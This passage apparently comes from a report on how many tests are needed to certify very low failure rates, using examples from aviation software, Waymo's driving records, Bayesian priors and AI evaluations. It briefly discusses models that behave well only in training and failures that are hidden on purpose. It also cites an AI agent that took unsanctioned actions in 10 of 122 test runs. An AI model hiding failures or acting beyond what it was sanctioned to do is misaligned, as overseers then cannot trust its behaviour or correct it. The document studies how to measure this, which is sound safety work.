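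To look for a model that behaves well only in training, Wu and Hilton suggest making the input distribution D so broad that it gives some small probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could never satisfy it by accident. The test would also need an estimator that works on deliberately hidden failures, and neither their benchmark nor the 2026 one included any.

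## Operating records: what software, driverless cars and deployed AI have shown

Aviation engineers faced the 3/ε rule long before anyone applied it to language models. The usual limit for critical aircraft systems is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That is 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft.

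The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That figure implies about 100 million hours of flying. If the fleet retired without a failure, its record would still only put an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour on the failure rate, 30 times the limit.

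### Testing and repairing software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit runs for 1.14 million years on average before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure takes 114 years on average. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target would take three times as long, even if no copy failed.

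These times are so long partly because a flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, any of which could cause a failure. To meet the target, it can fail on at most 2.8 inputs in 10¹⁵. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 1.3 years of testing. A chatbot is closer to the second case, because a tester can run thousands of separate queries at once. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and the grader then matter more than the number of tests.

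Developers also repair software as they test it. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the resulting improvement, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

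Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because common faults show up first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures grew 3.7-fold while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Separate teams can write two versions of a program so that one can catch the other's mistakes. If the versions failed independently, each on one input in 100,000, both would fail on only one in ten billion. But experiments found a much smaller improvement, partly because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other.

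The same problem arises when a developer puts a filter after a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 queries and the filter is supposed to miss one harmful answer in 1,000. Together they would let through one in a million. To certify the filter's miss rate without assuming that the two fail independently, a tester needs about 3,000 of this chatbot's own harmful answers. Collecting those takes about 3 million random queries, as many as certifying the whole system directly.

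### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The first row of the table gives the distance needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars' rate is no higher than the benchmark. The second gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of showing an improvement if the cars' true rate is 20% below the benchmark.

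| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better than the benchmark, if 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't show before release, by test-driving alone, that their cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

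Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent company, has since driven nearly the first of these distances with no human driver. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts its total at 271.3 million driverless miles in five US cities by the end of June 2026, growing by about 50 million each quarter. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

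The next table shows what can be concluded from those miles. The intersection counts come from El Español. The other injury counts are approximate, calculated from published rates, percentages and numbers of crashes avoided, some of which come from Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The last column is calculated by assuming that the human benchmark is exact and that crashes are independent.

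| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | At least 80% |
| Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | At least 94% |
| Injury and a pedestrian | 92 | 6 | At least 87% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | At least 87% |
| Death | 3 (national rate) | At least 1 | None |

The record therefore tightly bounds the rate of crashes with injuries, including serious ones, but not the rate of fatal crashes. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. Federal data described by tucson.com in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* include one death, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was then hit by another car. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. Even if this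 was the only death in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the rate is 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09.

If driverless cars really cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, we could have the evidence fairly soon. Such cars would have an 87% chance of passing a test that was set in advance at 578 million miles and allowed up to two deaths. At its present pace, Waymo will have driven that far by about the start of 2028. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles is much larger because it is for detecting a 20% improvement, which is much harder.

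The human benchmark is also uncertain. According to Clubic, Waymo builds it from police reports and applies a 32% correction for injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes over 50 million Waymo miles driven between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's rates for crashes of all kinds as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

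The failure rate here also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Federal records count any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property as a crash. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months of these records, and most of those crashes hurt nobody.

These figures apply only to the places and conditions where the cars drove. Quartz (2026) notes that the miles were all on city roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. The insurers' study found that Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers in Austin, though far fewer overall. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven only 5.4 million miles by March 2026. At the five-city average, human drivers would have had about one serious crash over that distance, so having none there would be little evidence about Waymo's rate of serious crashes.

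Miles driven also give little information about faults that could strike the whole fleet at once. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as one such risk. If an attack or a bad update could disable every car on the same day, the relevant number of tests is closer to the number of days than the number of miles. A record of 2,000 days without such an event would bound its rate at only one in 670 days.

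### Starting from what is already known

A certificate assumes nothing about the system, but engineers usually know something about it before testing begins. A December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replies to Kalra and Paddock that nobody would develop a car without many precautions, so the useful question is how much test driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

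A tester using Bayesian statistics gives each possible failure rate a prior probability and updates it after seeing the results. With one simple prior meant to represent ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini find that a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. Under that prior, a tester would have to observe a billion hours without a failure before giving the system an even chance of running for a billion more without one.

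A more confident prior reduces the testing needed, but the conclusion may then come almost entirely from the prior. In one example, a tester watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. One prior that supports this conclusion already gave a million failure-free hours a 46% chance before the test began.

A full prior is hard to state honestly, because nobody has a separate opinion about every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts instead from a single claim and an expert's confidence in it. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one input in 100,000. That leaves open a 1% chance that the system always fails, so the probability of failure on the next input could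 be as high as about 1%.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines this kind of limited statement with test results. Suppose the expert gives a probability θ that the model is near-perfect, meaning that its failure rate is so low that it would almost certainly pass any feasible test. The expert says nothing about how the remaining probability is spread. In the worst case, it all lies just above the limit ε, where a bad model is hardest to detect. After n clean tests, the probability that μ exceeds ε is then

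(1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ).

To bring this down to 5%, the tester needs about ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/ε tests. The table gives the numbers for ε = one in a million.

| Prior probability that the model is near-perfect | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 million |
| 10% | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

An expert who starts 50% sure needs almost the same number of tests as the 3 million that the ordinary rule requires. A more sceptical expert needs more, and one who starts 95% sure needs none. A small test barely raises confidence. After 1,000 tests without a failure, an expert who started 90% sure is 90.01% sure.

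So the argument is mostly about what evidence supports a value of θ. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that good engineering practice and proofs of correctness are evidence that a system has no faults at all, which is the kind of evidence required to set θ. A developer's past record is also evidence, but it is weak. If a method has succeeded in all ten earlier projects, and the tester started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is 11/12, or about 92%. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone could verify the earlier successes, which is difficult at very low failure rates.

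Both assumptions are doubtful for a new language model. Its developer has no proof that it is free of faults, and earlier models of the same kind have had known failures, so a 90% prior that it is near-perfect would be hard to defend. The result also holds only for people who accept the prior, so a regulator who doesn't share the developer's confidence would still need tests.

### Trial counts in AI evaluations

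Published evaluations of AI models for severe behaviour usually involve far fewer trials than these calculations require, especially when each trial is a long task. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

If the runs were independent, 10 failures in 122 runs show at 95% confidence that the failure rate in that test was at least 4.5%. A small evaluation can therefore reveal a common problem. But if all 122 runs had been clean, they would have shown only that the rate was below about 2.4%. At that rate, a service that runs a million similar tasks a day could still have 24,000 failures a day. Certifying a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, 246 times as many runs as AISI reported.

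The table compares that number with others from evaluations and audits. The bounds assume independent trials.

| Trials | Typical use | Bound after a clean result | Failures allowed per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Smallest audits described by Zhou and colleagues | 26% | 260,000 |
| 50 | Largest audits in the same range | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 122 | AISI's agent runs | 2.4% | 24,000 |
| 520 | A standard set of harmful requests | 0.57% | 5,700 |
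| 10,000 | Answers to one request, in Angell and colleagues' experiment | 0.03% | 300 |

The bound in the last row applies only to that one request, not to the range of requests that users might send.

Evaluators also tend to choose scenarios likely to provoke misbehavior. This makes failures easier to find, but the measured failure rate doesn't apply directly to ordinary use. A test with no failures is reassuring if ordinary tasks are less likely to provoke misbehavior. However, using that result to bound μ requires a proven limit on how much more likely any failing input is in use than in the test.

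### Monitoring after release

A released model receives more inputs than any laboratory could supply, and they come from real use. Chatterji and colleagues reported that ChatGPT received 2,627 million messages a day, a rate at which 3 million arrive in less than two minutes. A day without a failure would bound the failure rate at about one in a billion. The realism of the inputs matters as much as their number, because, as Hamlet observed in 1985, software commonly passes strict tests designed to imitate real use, then fails badly as soon as people start using it.

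Someone still has to grade the outputs. If an automatic grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, a day of that traffic produces about 26 million flags, too many for people to review. The operator can instead grade a random sample of 3 million messages. Grading it takes as much work as grading a laboratory test of the same size and gives the same bound, but the sample certainly came from D. User complaints can't replace the sample, because many users won't notice or report a failure. According to Infobae, David Harkey, president of the insurers' institute, warned that even for driverless cars, current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

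When a model is monitored in live use, its failures affect real people. Certifying a failure-rate limit of ε takes about 3/ε inputs, so a model exactly at the limit fails about three times over those inputs, whatever ε is. An operator can keep the harm near that level by releasing the model to a few users first and stopping if it fails, provided that someone notices quickly. Three wrong dates do trivial harm, and three minor collisions may be acceptable. If a single failure could be catastrophic, live use isn't an acceptable way to look for it.

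A long record of reliability can also end suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Every update weakens the evidence further, because the operating record comes from the old model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the software worse by any amount. In some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. To use the old record as evidence for the new version, the developer would have to show that the new version fails on almost no inputs where the old one succeeded, which takes about as many tests as starting again.

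Waymo's record over 271.3 million miles is similarly an average across all the changes the company made along the way. A software version used for one quarter would drive about 50 million miles. A quarter without a death would show that its death rate was at most 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate. A quarter without a serious crash would be more informative, because it would show that the version's serious-crash rate was at least 72% below the human rate.

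Whether a chatbot can collect enough answers before its next update depends on its traffic. Certifying a failure rate below one in a billion requires grading 3 billion answers. A service with a million queries a day would need more than eight years to collect that many. A service as large as ChatGPT receives enough messages in just over a day, but would still have to grade the answers.
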